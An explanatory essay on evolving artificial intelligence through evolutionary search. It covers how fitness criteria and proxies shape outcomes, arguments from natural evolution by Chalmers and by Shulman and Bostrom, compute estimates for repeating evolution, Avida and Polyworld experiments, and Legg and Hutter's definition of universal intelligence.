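# Evolving artificial intelligence: open-ended search and the choice of fitness criteria

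## What is evolutionary search, and what does a fitness criterion do?

Evolutionary search looks for good designs by imitating natural selection inside a computer. A program holds many candidate designs at once, measures each of them, discards the weaker ones, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats this over many generations. The field that studies such methods is called evolutionary computation. In *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, Eiben and Smith trace the idea back to the invention of the computer. Researchers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s under several names, including genetic algorithms and evolution strategies, and the branches merged in the 1990s. Engineers have since applied it to solar cells, protein structure and the control of container cranes. NASA's ST5 spacecraft flew with an antenna found by evolutionary search, which generated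 and tested thousands of designs, many with shapes that an expert would be unlikely to draw.

Evolutionary search especially appeals to people who want to build intelligent machines because biological evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence, as Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* points out. Anyone who tries to evolve machine intelligence must choose a fitness criterion, the rule that determines which candidates the search keeps and copies.

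### The loop

An evolutionary search begins with a population, a set of candidates that are usually random guesses. The computer stores a description of each candidate, such as a row of numbers, a string of bits or the text of a program. This inherited description is called the genotype, a term borrowed from biology. The phenotype is what the computer produces when it runs the description or builds from it, such as a robot's way of walking or a program's answers. Eiben and Smith therefore describe the algorithm as working on two levels, with variation changing genotypes and evaluation measuring phenotypes. In robotics they add a further link, because the genotype specifies a body and a controller, which produce behaviour only in contact with an environment, and the score is based on that behaviour.

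A small change to a solution's encoding can make a large difference to the solution itself. *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2015) uses the example of the integer 19, which a computer can store as the bits 10011. Flipping the last bit changes the number to 18, while flipping the first changes it to 3.

Variation comes from mutation, which randomly changes one parent's genotype, and recombination (or crossover), which mixes the genotypes of two or more parents. The computer then evaluates the offspring and selects the parents of the next generation. This cycle repeats until time runs out or a candidate is good enough.

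Eiben and Smith observe that progress in this loop depends on similar individuals having similar fitness. When they do, altered copies of good candidates tend to be fairly good, and some will be better. Otherwise, the search amounts to guessing. They also observe that only the translation from genotype to phenotype and the measure of fitness depend on the problem. Selection uses only the fitness values, so a quality that doesn't affect those values has no effect on which candidates reproduce, however much the experimenter cares about it.

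### Six walking robots

Suppose that six small programs each control a simulated robot for one minute. Each program's genotype is two numbers, the robot's stride length and its number of steps. The phenotype is the resulting walk. In this invented simulator, the distance covered is stride times steps, and the energy used, in joules, is the number of steps times the square of the stride in centimetres, divided by 1,000. Longer strides therefore use more energy to cover the same distance.

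| Program | Stride (cm) | Steps | Distance (m) | Energy (J) | Metres per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 12 | 36 | 0.33 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 30 | 150 | 0.20 |
| D | 10 | 60 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| E | 40 | 60 | 24 | 96 | 0.25 |
| F | 40 | 20 | 8 | 32 | 0.25 |

If the criterion is distance, the search keeps the best two of the six programs, C and E, and makes two copies of each, changing one number in each copy. One copy of C has a stride of 55 centimetres and covers 33 metres; the other takes 50 steps and covers 25. One copy of E takes 70 steps and covers 28 metres; the other takes 40 and covers 16. The average distance rises from 15 metres in the original population to 26 in the new one, whose best program walks 33.

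Half of the mutants did worse than their parents. If the search had filled the four places with exact copies of C and E instead, the average would have been slightly higher, at 27 metres, but the best robot would have stayed at 30 metres in every later generation. So selection raised the average, while mutation lowered it slightly but produced the one robot that walked further than any before.

If the first six robots are ranked by metres per joule instead, with the simulator and the loop unchanged, the parents are D and A. D came last on distance, and C, which came first, is now last. The robots in the two searches would differ more with each generation, because selection by distance favours long, rapid strides, while selection by metres per joule favours short ones. In this simulator, metres per joule is 10 divided by the stride length, whatever the number of steps, so the score rises without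 limit as the stride shrinks, and the best robot hardly moves.

*The Basics*, the second chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, describes a thought experiment about a simulated ant colony. Selecting ants by their individual scores fills the colony with ants that look after themselves, while selecting by the colony's total score favours whatever helps the colony.

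### Explicit and implicit selection

In the robot example, somebody chose a quantity and had the computer sort by it. This is explicit selection, in which a score or choice imposed from outside determines which candidates reproduce. A fitness function is a criterion in the form of a formula or test that scores each candidate, and the evaluator is the person, program or model that applies the criterion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares explicit selection to horse breeding, where the breeder chooses which animals to mate in the hope of faster or smaller foals.

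In implicit selection, candidates live in an environment with limited resources, and those that survive and copy themselves make up the next generation without anyone choosing them. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) describes the standard example, Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray placed a single self-copying program in a block of blank computer memory. Copying errors supplied variation, and the operating system removed older programs when the memory filled up. Although the system awarded no points, the programs became faster at copying themselves, and short parasites appeared that could reproduce only with the help of longer host programs. Ray had argued for this design because he thought creatures free to exploit one another would arrive at "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of".

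The word "fitness" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. As *Open-endedness in synthetic biology* notes, biologists generally reserve it for reproductive success, whereas in evolutionary computing it means the quality of a solution. According to *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023), an organism in nature counts as fit after the event, because its traits allowed it to survive and reproduce. In most evolutionary computing, the experimenter lists the desired traits beforehand and lets a candidate reproduce because it has them.

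Many systems fall between the two. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains that the programs in Avida, a successor to Tierra, must copy their own instructions and compete for memory and processor time. But they can also reproduce faster by solving computational problems that the experimenter has specified, so the experimenter is still breeding them, in part, for the ability to solve those problems.

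It is also hard to remove the designer's influence. Implicit selection takes the designer's preferences out of the scoring rule, but some of them return in the way the world is built. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, reports a system with no fitness score in which 7 of 12 runs kept up evolutionary activity over 10,000 generations, meaning that enough changes to the genomes persisted for more than 500 generations. In all seven, the complexity of the organisms levelled off. Twelve runs is a small sample, and a criterion of sorts remained, because the program chose survivors by comparing organisms on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interaction, three qualities that somebody had to pick. Tierra is less constrained, but its programs could still interact only in the ways that Ray's programming language allowed, and Taylor reports that every run ended in stasis.

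### Neuroevolution, and why a ranking is enough

Neuroevolution applies the loop to artificial neural networks, the layers of simple connected computing units behind most current AI. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which set the strength of each connection. The *Introduction* to Risi and his co-authors' textbook gives a simple recipe, which is to try 100 random sets of weights on a task, keep the best 20, and replace the other 80 with recombined and mutated versions of those 20. The structure of the network can evolve as well. NEAT, published by Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen in 2002, varies weights and connections together. It also groups similar networks into species, which gives a new structure some protection while its weights adapt. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) briefly reviews this work and notes that much of it still measures networks against relatively explicit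 objectives, such as fixed benchmarks or contests with a clear winner.

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent rather than evolutionary search. The trainer chooses an error function, and backpropagation computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. All the weights then take a small step in the direction that reduces the error. This is very efficient, but it requires an error that changes gradually with the weights, which a plain pass or fail measure doesn't provide. And if the only feedback is a single reward at the end of a long series of actions, there may be no reliable way to work out which action deserved the credit.

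Selection can work without a numerical score. The rule in the robot example, which keeps the top few candidates and drops the rest, is called truncation selection. It uses only the candidates' order, so C and E would still have become the parents if the distances had been replaced by ranks from first to sixth. Tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them, also needs only their order.

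Some methods do use the size of the scores. In roulette-wheel selection a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, so on distance C would have 30 chances in 90 and D only 6. Certain evolution strategies go further and estimate a slope from the scores themselves. They scatter N candidates z₁ to z_N at random around a centre μ, with a spread of σ, and then move the centre:

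μ ← μ + α · (1/N) · Σ F(zᵢ) · (zᵢ − μ) / σ²

Here F is the fitness of a candidate and α sets the size of the step. Each candidate moves the centre towards itself in proportion to its score. The method estimates the slope of the average fitness around the centre, so the fitness function need not have a derivative. OpenAI used a version of this in 2017 and spread the work over 1,440 processes, each of which had to send the others only one number, the fitness result. Even with methods of this kind, practitioners often replace the raw scores with values based on rank. *The Basics* gives the example of a population of 101, in which the worst candidate receives −0.50, the next −0.49, and so on up to 0.50 for the best. This stops one extreme score from dominating the update.

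Searching without a gradient takes more computation. Random changes to a network often make it worse before any of them makes it better, a drawback Miikkulainen acknowledged in an interview with Quanta Magazine. But the experimenter has much more freedom in choosing the fitness criterion, which only has to rank candidates or divide them into those that reproduce and those that do not. For example, candidates can reproduce because a person clicked on them as favourites, or simply because they survived.

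### A criterion for intelligence

The experimenter still has to decide what to select for. Lehman and colleagues describe an engineer who wants a stable gait for a legged robot and decides to measure how far the robot walks before it falls. Distance is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that the search selects for in place of the quality the engineer wants. *Evolutionary Computing* defines the fitness function as a "heuristic estimation of solution quality", which allows for a gap between the two. That gap can be wide. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts of surprising results, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. One of their four categories is misspecified fitness functions, where the search produced what the measure rewarded but the experimenter had meant something else. Because the collection includes only surprises, it can't show how often this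 happens, but it does show that competent people make the mistake.

Even modest kinds of intelligent behaviour are harder to specify than what an antenna has to do. The textbook's *Introduction* gives the example of a video-game companion that helps the player in a believable, human-like way, and notes that many of its characteristics are hard to describe, although a player would recognise them on sight. Nobody has a formula for general intelligence. A score on a set of puzzles, survival in a simulated world and a judge's opinion are all proxies for it.

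The proxy also has to keep working as the candidates change. If the criterion is a difficult exam, a population of random programs will all score zero, so parents are chosen at random. If the exam is easy, selection works until every candidate has full marks, and then the choice becomes random again. An exam between these extremes can be deceptive, meaning that better scores lead away from the goal. Replacing the exam with a human judge means relying on that person's judgement of systems unlike any they have met before.

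Metres per joule was a defensible criterion for choosing among the six robots in the table. Its fault appeared only in robots with much shorter strides, which did not yet exist. Anyone choosing a criterion for evolving intelligence faces the same problem with far less information. They can test the criterion on the first generation, but it must also work for descendants that may have nothing recognisable in common with the original programs.

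## Does natural evolution show that artificial intelligence can be evolved?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan, and the philosopher David Chalmers and others take this as a reason to think that people can produce intelligence too. Chalmers (2010) gives a short version of the argument in *The Singularity*. Its first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and its second is that if evolution produced it, then people can produce artificial intelligence of the same level before long. By "before long" he means within centuries, and he leaves aside what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision to stop the research. The second premise is appealing because people can plan and evolution can't, so people should reach intelligence much faster.

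Chalmers mentions several objections to this argument, including that evolution may have needed a history too complex for anyone to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that they concern only evolution without supernatural help or extraordinary luck. This makes the second premise harder to deny. But the first premise is now open to the doubt about luck, and the fact that humans evolved is no longer enough to establish it.

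Chalmers also thinks that artificial evolution is an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Whoever evolved a human-level system could soon improve the algorithm, run it for longer and get something more intelligent. Biological reproduction doesn't obviously qualify, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain, has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later answer to critics, Chalmers adds that the method need not be extendible without limit, since a small extension is enough to pass the human level. Even a small extension, however, needs a fitness criterion that can still distinguish between candidates at that level.

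### Two versions of the argument

Chalmers's premises leave open whether engineers would copy evolution's method or merely take encouragement from its success. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, treat these as two arguments. The first, the argument from problem difficulty, has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
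3. If evolution could do this without extreme difficulty, engineers can build a machine of human-level intelligence without extreme difficulty too.
4. If engineers can build one without extreme difficulty, they probably will before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. The third needs support from outside the argument, such as evidence that AI researchers are good at finding new solutions. But too much confidence in the researchers would make the argument from evolution unnecessary, because anyone who had it would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that people managed and evolution finds hard. He therefore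 treats evolution's success as an upper bound on how difficult the problem is for engineers, and the real difficulty is probably well below it.

Their second version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection carried out in our past. Genetic algorithms on those computers would then produce results comparable to nature's, including human-level intelligence. This version matters most for anyone who wants to evolve intelligence, and its new premise can at least be quantified. But both versions depend on the second premise, that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

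### Why success on Earth is weak evidence

Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation that evolves and looks into its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence. This is an observation selection effect, because the conditions that allow anyone to make an observation also determine what they will observe. The existence of humans therefore can't by itself show that the second premise is true.

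Shulman's slides compare intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet, so the existence of bats is evidence that it isn't. The existence of intelligence on our planet is not evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because if it had not evolved here, nobody would be here to observe its absence.

How much follows from this depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms; if tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who exist. Everyone would be in such a room after heads but only 1% after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption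 adds that your existence is itself evidence for tails, by 100 to 1, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be far more observers like us if it did. If we start from even odds, the assumption makes the first of the two suppositions about planets 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the second. Hardly any biological evidence could outweigh that, which some people will see as a reason to distrust the assumption. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that we evolved doesn't help us tell how easily intelligence evolves, so we have to rely on the details of natural history.

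Separate lineages can evolve the same ability, which is called convergent evolution. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever on their own branches. The selection effect requires only that the line leading to us succeeded, so these other cases count against the idea that a simple nervous system needs extraordinary luck to evolve into a clever animal's. But all these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, and that first step could have been the lucky one. Also, none of the other lineages reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented this by occupying the niche first.

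The timing of our evolution is also evidence of how many hard steps it took. Suppose people have one hour to pick several locks in a row by trial and error, and we look only at those who succeed. The economist Robin Hanson showed that the hard locks will all take them about the same time, and that the time left at the end will be about as long again. Earth has roughly 1.1 billion years of habitability left after some 4.5 billion, which suggests that there were only a few hard steps. In Hanson's model with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that evolved intelligence would have done so this early. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step fell in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. The method limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was, because among the successes, a lock that would normally take a million years to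 pick takes about as long as one that would normally take ten hours.

Where the hard steps fell matters to engineers, because they don't have to reinvent the cell to build an AI. An unlikely origin of life would therefore be no obstacle, but an unlikely design for the early nervous system might be. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect doesn't severely weaken the evolutionary argument, since one assumption supports the second premise strongly and the other perhaps moderately. Chalmers, in his reply, is fairly sympathetic to the Self-Indication Assumption, but he still gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relies mainly on brain emulation. That seems fair, because natural history rules out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but it can't rule out one very unlikely early step.

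### What it would cost to repeat evolution

If intelligence was not hard to evolve, the argument from evolutionary algorithms still depends on how much computation it would take to repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom begin with the fitness function, which typically uses the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm. Measuring a candidate's intelligence would plausibly require simulating its brain as it develops and learns, so they count neurons instead of organisms. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. They multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Humans before agriculture contributed fewer than 10¹⁸.

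The next input is the cost of simulating one neuron for one second, which depends on the level of detail. Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. Finally, a billion years of evolution has to fit into a one-year run, so the computer must work a billion times faster than life. The required speed is

10²⁵ neurons × operations per neuron per second × 10⁹.

Shulman and Bostrom state the result as a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one does not:

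| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Speed for a one-year run (FLOPS) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems of neurons, treated abstractly | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley (electrically realistic) | 1,200,000 | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron in many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

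The least computationally demanding model requires 10³⁴ FLOPS, a thousand times the stated minimum of 10³¹. Reaching that minimum would require a model that used only one operation per neuron every 17 minutes.

The difference affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even a century of progress at the recent rate would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers had recently been gaining a factor of ten about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate brings about 15 factors of ten, which would take the K computer's speed to roughly 10³¹ FLOPS. That is their own lower figure, so the gap would roughly close. With the corrected figure, their conclusion holds, and closing the gap would take twenty years beyond that century.

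The last column of the table multiplies each speed by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. Totals are easier to compare with other estimates because they do not depend on how long the run lasts. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. One of its estimates, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. Ajeya Cotra takes the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she puts at 10,000 operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at once and 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

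That is within a factor of about three of the lowest estimate in the table, although Cotra counted worms and Shulman and Bostrom counted insects. With Shulman and Bostrom's printed minimum, the two estimates would have differed by a factor of about 300. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since each input could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Cotra is sceptical of this anchor and says she spent less time on it than on any other part of her report. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, notes that the anchor has a weight of only 10% in her final forecast. A later reassessment, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, uses thermodynamics to derive a slightly lower upper bound of 1.79 × 10⁴⁰.

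The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Larger runs have probably taken place since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an unofficial guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Cotra's anchor is 200 trillion times the Grok 4 figure, and the row of the table that requires the most computation is nearly 10²⁵ times that figure. According to Epoch AI, training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, training runs would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about twenty years, but part of the growth comes from companies spending more on each run, and they can't keep multiplying their budgets for that long.

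### Why the real cost could be higher

These totals cover only brains. Sempere objects that neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation of evolution must also compute the world that the stimuli come from, just as a program that learns Go needs a board as well as a player. He doesn't know how detailed that world would have to be, and considers possibilities ranging from the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 500 billion operations per second, to a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere.

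The amount of computation needed depends heavily on whether the animals can share a world. One copy of Minecraft for all of them would add almost nothing to Cotra's 10²⁵ operations per second. A separate copy for each worm would multiply the computation by fifty million, because the game needs fifty million times as much as the worm's nervous system. A commenter on Sempere's post thought that very long runs of fairly simple games might be enough. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that most resembles nature. Evolving robots in the real world would avoid simulating physics, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that it might then take millions of years to repeat the important developments.

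The computation required could be much greater if Earth was lucky. Every estimate so far covers the history of one planet, and we know about that planet only because intelligence evolved there. If a history like Earth's leads to intelligence one time in a million, an engineer should expect to simulate about a million of them, which raises Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The observation selection effect therefore bears on the amount of computation needed as well as on the second premise.

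### Why it could be lower

However, most natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Much selection acted on parasites and the immune systems that fight them. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom argue that an engineer could avoid much of this waste, for example by using a graded series of intelligence tests as the fitness function. They can't say how much this would save; "for aught we know", it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

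That range is too wide to settle whether the plan is feasible. With a reduction of ten orders of magnitude, even the version in the table that needs the least computation would take about 60,000 times as much as Grok 4's training run. With a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude, the version that needs the most would take roughly as much as that run.

Changing the selection criterion would probably reduce the computation needed the most, but it would also weaken the argument from natural evolution. Life on Earth is evidence that intelligence can arise when organisms survive and reproduce in a rich environment full of other organisms. An engineer who replaces those conditions with a criterion that takes less computation is running a different search, and the success of natural evolution is only indirect evidence that the new search will work.

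## What has to be rewarded before intelligence evolves?

Researchers have tested selection criteria in artificial worlds small enough to run many times. In some of these worlds, programs or simulated animals only have to survive and reproduce. In others, the experimenter also rewards particular skills. Experimenters might also be able to measure intelligence itself and select by the score, but this requires a definition that a computer can apply.

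### Survival alone

Ray's Tierra comes close to a pure test of survival. It produced faster copiers and parasites before every run came to a standstill. A program in Tierra has no body. Taylor (2018) points out in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* that the program's behaviour is whatever the simulated processor does when it executes the program's instructions. Only copying mattered, and shorter programs had less to copy, so instructions for doing anything else would mostly have been a burden. Russell Standish later measured the information content of Tierra's programs and found no growth in their complexity.

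Agents have more to do in Polyworld, a simulated ecology by Larry Yaeger. Each agent sees the world as a strip of pixels and has a neural network that controls how it moves, eats, mates and attacks. Genes set the number of neurons, the density of their connections and the rate at which those connections change with experience. Two agents have a child if they are in the same place and both try to mate, so reproduction doesn't depend on a score.

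Brains in such a world may become more complex without selection, because a population that starts with almost the simplest possible brains can only drift towards more complex ones. To separate selection from drift, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, ran ten pairs of simulations. In one run of each pair, the agents' behaviour affected whether they reproduced and how long they lived, and the computer recorded the time of every birth and death. In the other, births and deaths took place at the same times, but the computer randomly chose which agents reproduced and which died. Each run lasted 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations.

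They measured the complexity of each brain's activity with an approximation from information theory:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, a measure of how unpredictable its activity is. Each term in the sum is how unpredictable one neuron remains when the activity of all the others is known. If the neurons are independent, the terms add up to H(X) and C is zero. If they all do the same thing, the terms are zero, but H(X) is only the entropy of a single neuron, so C is small. C is high only when neurons behave differently from each other but still depend on each other.

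For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity grew faster with selection than without it, because the founding agents could not sustain their numbers and their descendants had to improve or die out. Complexity in the selected runs then levelled off. The runs without selection overtook them by about step 7,000 and stayed ahead until the end, averaging about 0.33 against 0.275. Yaeger and colleagues explain that the selected agents had become good enough for a simple world, where most further changes to their brains did harm. In three of the ten selected runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a better behaviour had appeared.

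The random runs also levelled off once their genes were thoroughly shuffled. Their agents had more complex brains even though they had never been selected for using them well, so C can't be a measure of intelligence. The experiment does show that selection for survival favours more complex brains only while the added complexity helps. Yaeger and colleagues expect a richer world to push complexity higher, but they had not tested this.

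### Rewarding simpler skills first

The physicist Christoph Adami, quoted in *Digital Evolution*, called Tierra "a proof of concept", but he wanted a system in which he could run controlled experiments, as biologists do with bacteria. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993, which rewards whichever tasks the researchers choose with extra processor time.

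Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how a difficult skill evolves. The skill was computing EQU, a logic function that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ. Avida's programming language has only one logical instruction, NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1. EQU takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

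They also rewarded eight simpler functions, which each take one to four NANDs. Performing a function that required n NANDs made a program run 2ⁿ times as fast, so the simplest functions doubled its speed and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied, but each function counted only once in a program's lifetime. A program that performed all nine would have run 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) times as fast as an equally long program that performed none.

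Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could only copy itself. When simpler functions were rewarded along with EQU, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only EQU was rewarded, it evolved in none of another 50, although more distinct programs arose in those populations on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The researchers also withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in all 36 possible combinations. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, and at least once under every combination. The success rate fell from 46% to 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. Evolving EQU therefore required rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

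Lenski and colleagues then traced one successful lineage step by step. The first program in it that performed EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed that ability. Simpler functions also needed 22 of those 35, so rewards for the simpler functions had kept many of the parts in place. But the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever carried this version. When the researchers undid that mutation in the program that performed EQU, it could no longer perform EQU. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation of this kind.

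One could object that rewarding the functions from which EQU can be built made success likely. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer in biology, but an engineer who wants to evolve general intelligence has a harder problem, because nobody knows which simpler skills it is built from or how to grade them.

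The environment can sometimes supply the intermediate stages. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) gave Avida programs no greater reward for hard functions than for easy ones. Programs needed only one function to obtain resources, and all began with the simplest, NOT. The researchers added parasites to half of the populations. A parasite could infect any host that performed at least one of the same functions, and it took 80% of the host's processor time.

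| Experiment | What earned a reward | Populations in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Lenski and colleagues | All nine functions, with more for harder ones | 23 of 50 |
| Lenski and colleagues | The same, without one or two simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| Lenski and colleagues | EQU only | 0 of 50 |
| Zaman and colleagues | Any function, with no extra for harder ones; parasites present | 17 of 50 |
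| Zaman and colleagues | Any function, with no extra for harder ones; no parasites | 0 of 50 |

A host could escape its parasites by switching to a different function. But the parasites kept the functions they had used against earlier hosts, often performing four or five at once, so returning to an abandoned function was dangerous. Most untried functions were harder. When the researchers replaced the parasites with a fixed mixture, or with a recording of parasites that could not respond to the hosts, the hosts did not become as complex.

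Zaman and colleagues ran their populations for five times as long as Lenski and colleagues did, so the figures of 17 and 23 are not directly comparable. The hosts in Zaman's experiment also performed a harder function without acquiring a wider range of skills, as most still performed only one function at a time.

### How learning evolved

A program that performs EQU does so in the same way throughout its life, but intelligence also involves learning. *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (Pontes, Mobley and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of Avida adapted to find out how learning begins. Each newborn program was placed at the start of a trail of nutrients, and each nutrient carried a number that gave the trail's next direction. The number for "straight ahead" was always the same, but the computer drew new numbers for "left" and "right" at every birth, so genes could not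 encode them. These numbers kept their meaning for the organism's whole life, so it could try a turn, see whether it was still on the trail, and remember what the number meant.

The score was the number of nutrients the organism reached, minus the number of empty squares it visited, divided by the length of the trail. A higher score made the organism's offspring run faster, so they could reproduce sooner.

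According to earlier theory, learning should evolve when conditions change between generations but stay stable within a lifetime, and when cues are reliable. All four environments in the experiment met these conditions, but learning evolved in only three. In the fourth, the first two turns of the trail were unpredictable, and none of the 50 populations evolved an organism that could get past the first turn. In the other three, the trail began with a pattern that stayed the same across generations, such as a first turn that was always to the right, and between 13 and 23 of the 50 populations in each environment reached the end.

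The predictable opening allowed reflexes to evolve. Organisms evolved the abilities to sense a cue, turn, step back from an empty square and store a number in memory, and learning then used the same abilities. EQU evolved in a similar way, except that here the separate abilities were not themselves rewarded. They helped because they took an organism a little further along the trail.

Even so, only 11 of the 54 populations that finished the trail learned what the cues meant. Another 42 used a strategy that Pontes and colleagues call error recovery, and one used a mixture of methods. In error recovery, an organism always turns the same way first. If it lands on an empty square, it steps back and turns the other way, but it makes the same mistake at the next such turn. This typically scored 78 to 84%, while learning scored 97 to 99%. Once a lineage had a reflex that worked this well, it had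 little to gain from learning. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), who used the same learning ability in a later study, also describe it as rare in Avida but able to evolve.

Some biologists doubt that learning needs special conditions to evolve. Hollis and Guillette, in *Associative Learning in Insects*, describe a growing view, especially among neuroscientists, that any animal with a nervous system should be able to learn. If so, learning came with nervous systems, and the important question is what made nervous systems advantageous. Avida can't settle this, because its organisms have no nervous system and must evolve memory and comparison one instruction at a time. An experimenter who evolves neural networks might find that learning evolves more easily.

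### Measuring intelligence directly

Arend Hintze, a researcher who evolves digital brains, thinks the lack of a definition of intelligence is a reason to use evolution. In *Evolving our way to artificial intelligence*, Hintze (2016) writes, "We can't engineer what we can't define." But an evolutionary search also needs a criterion, and if the world doesn't favour intelligence, somebody has to specify what to reward.

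The best-known attempt at a general definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, any system that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward, so it defines the goal as well as the surroundings. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is a weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments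 in E.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a polynomial that continues with 58 also fits those four numbers.

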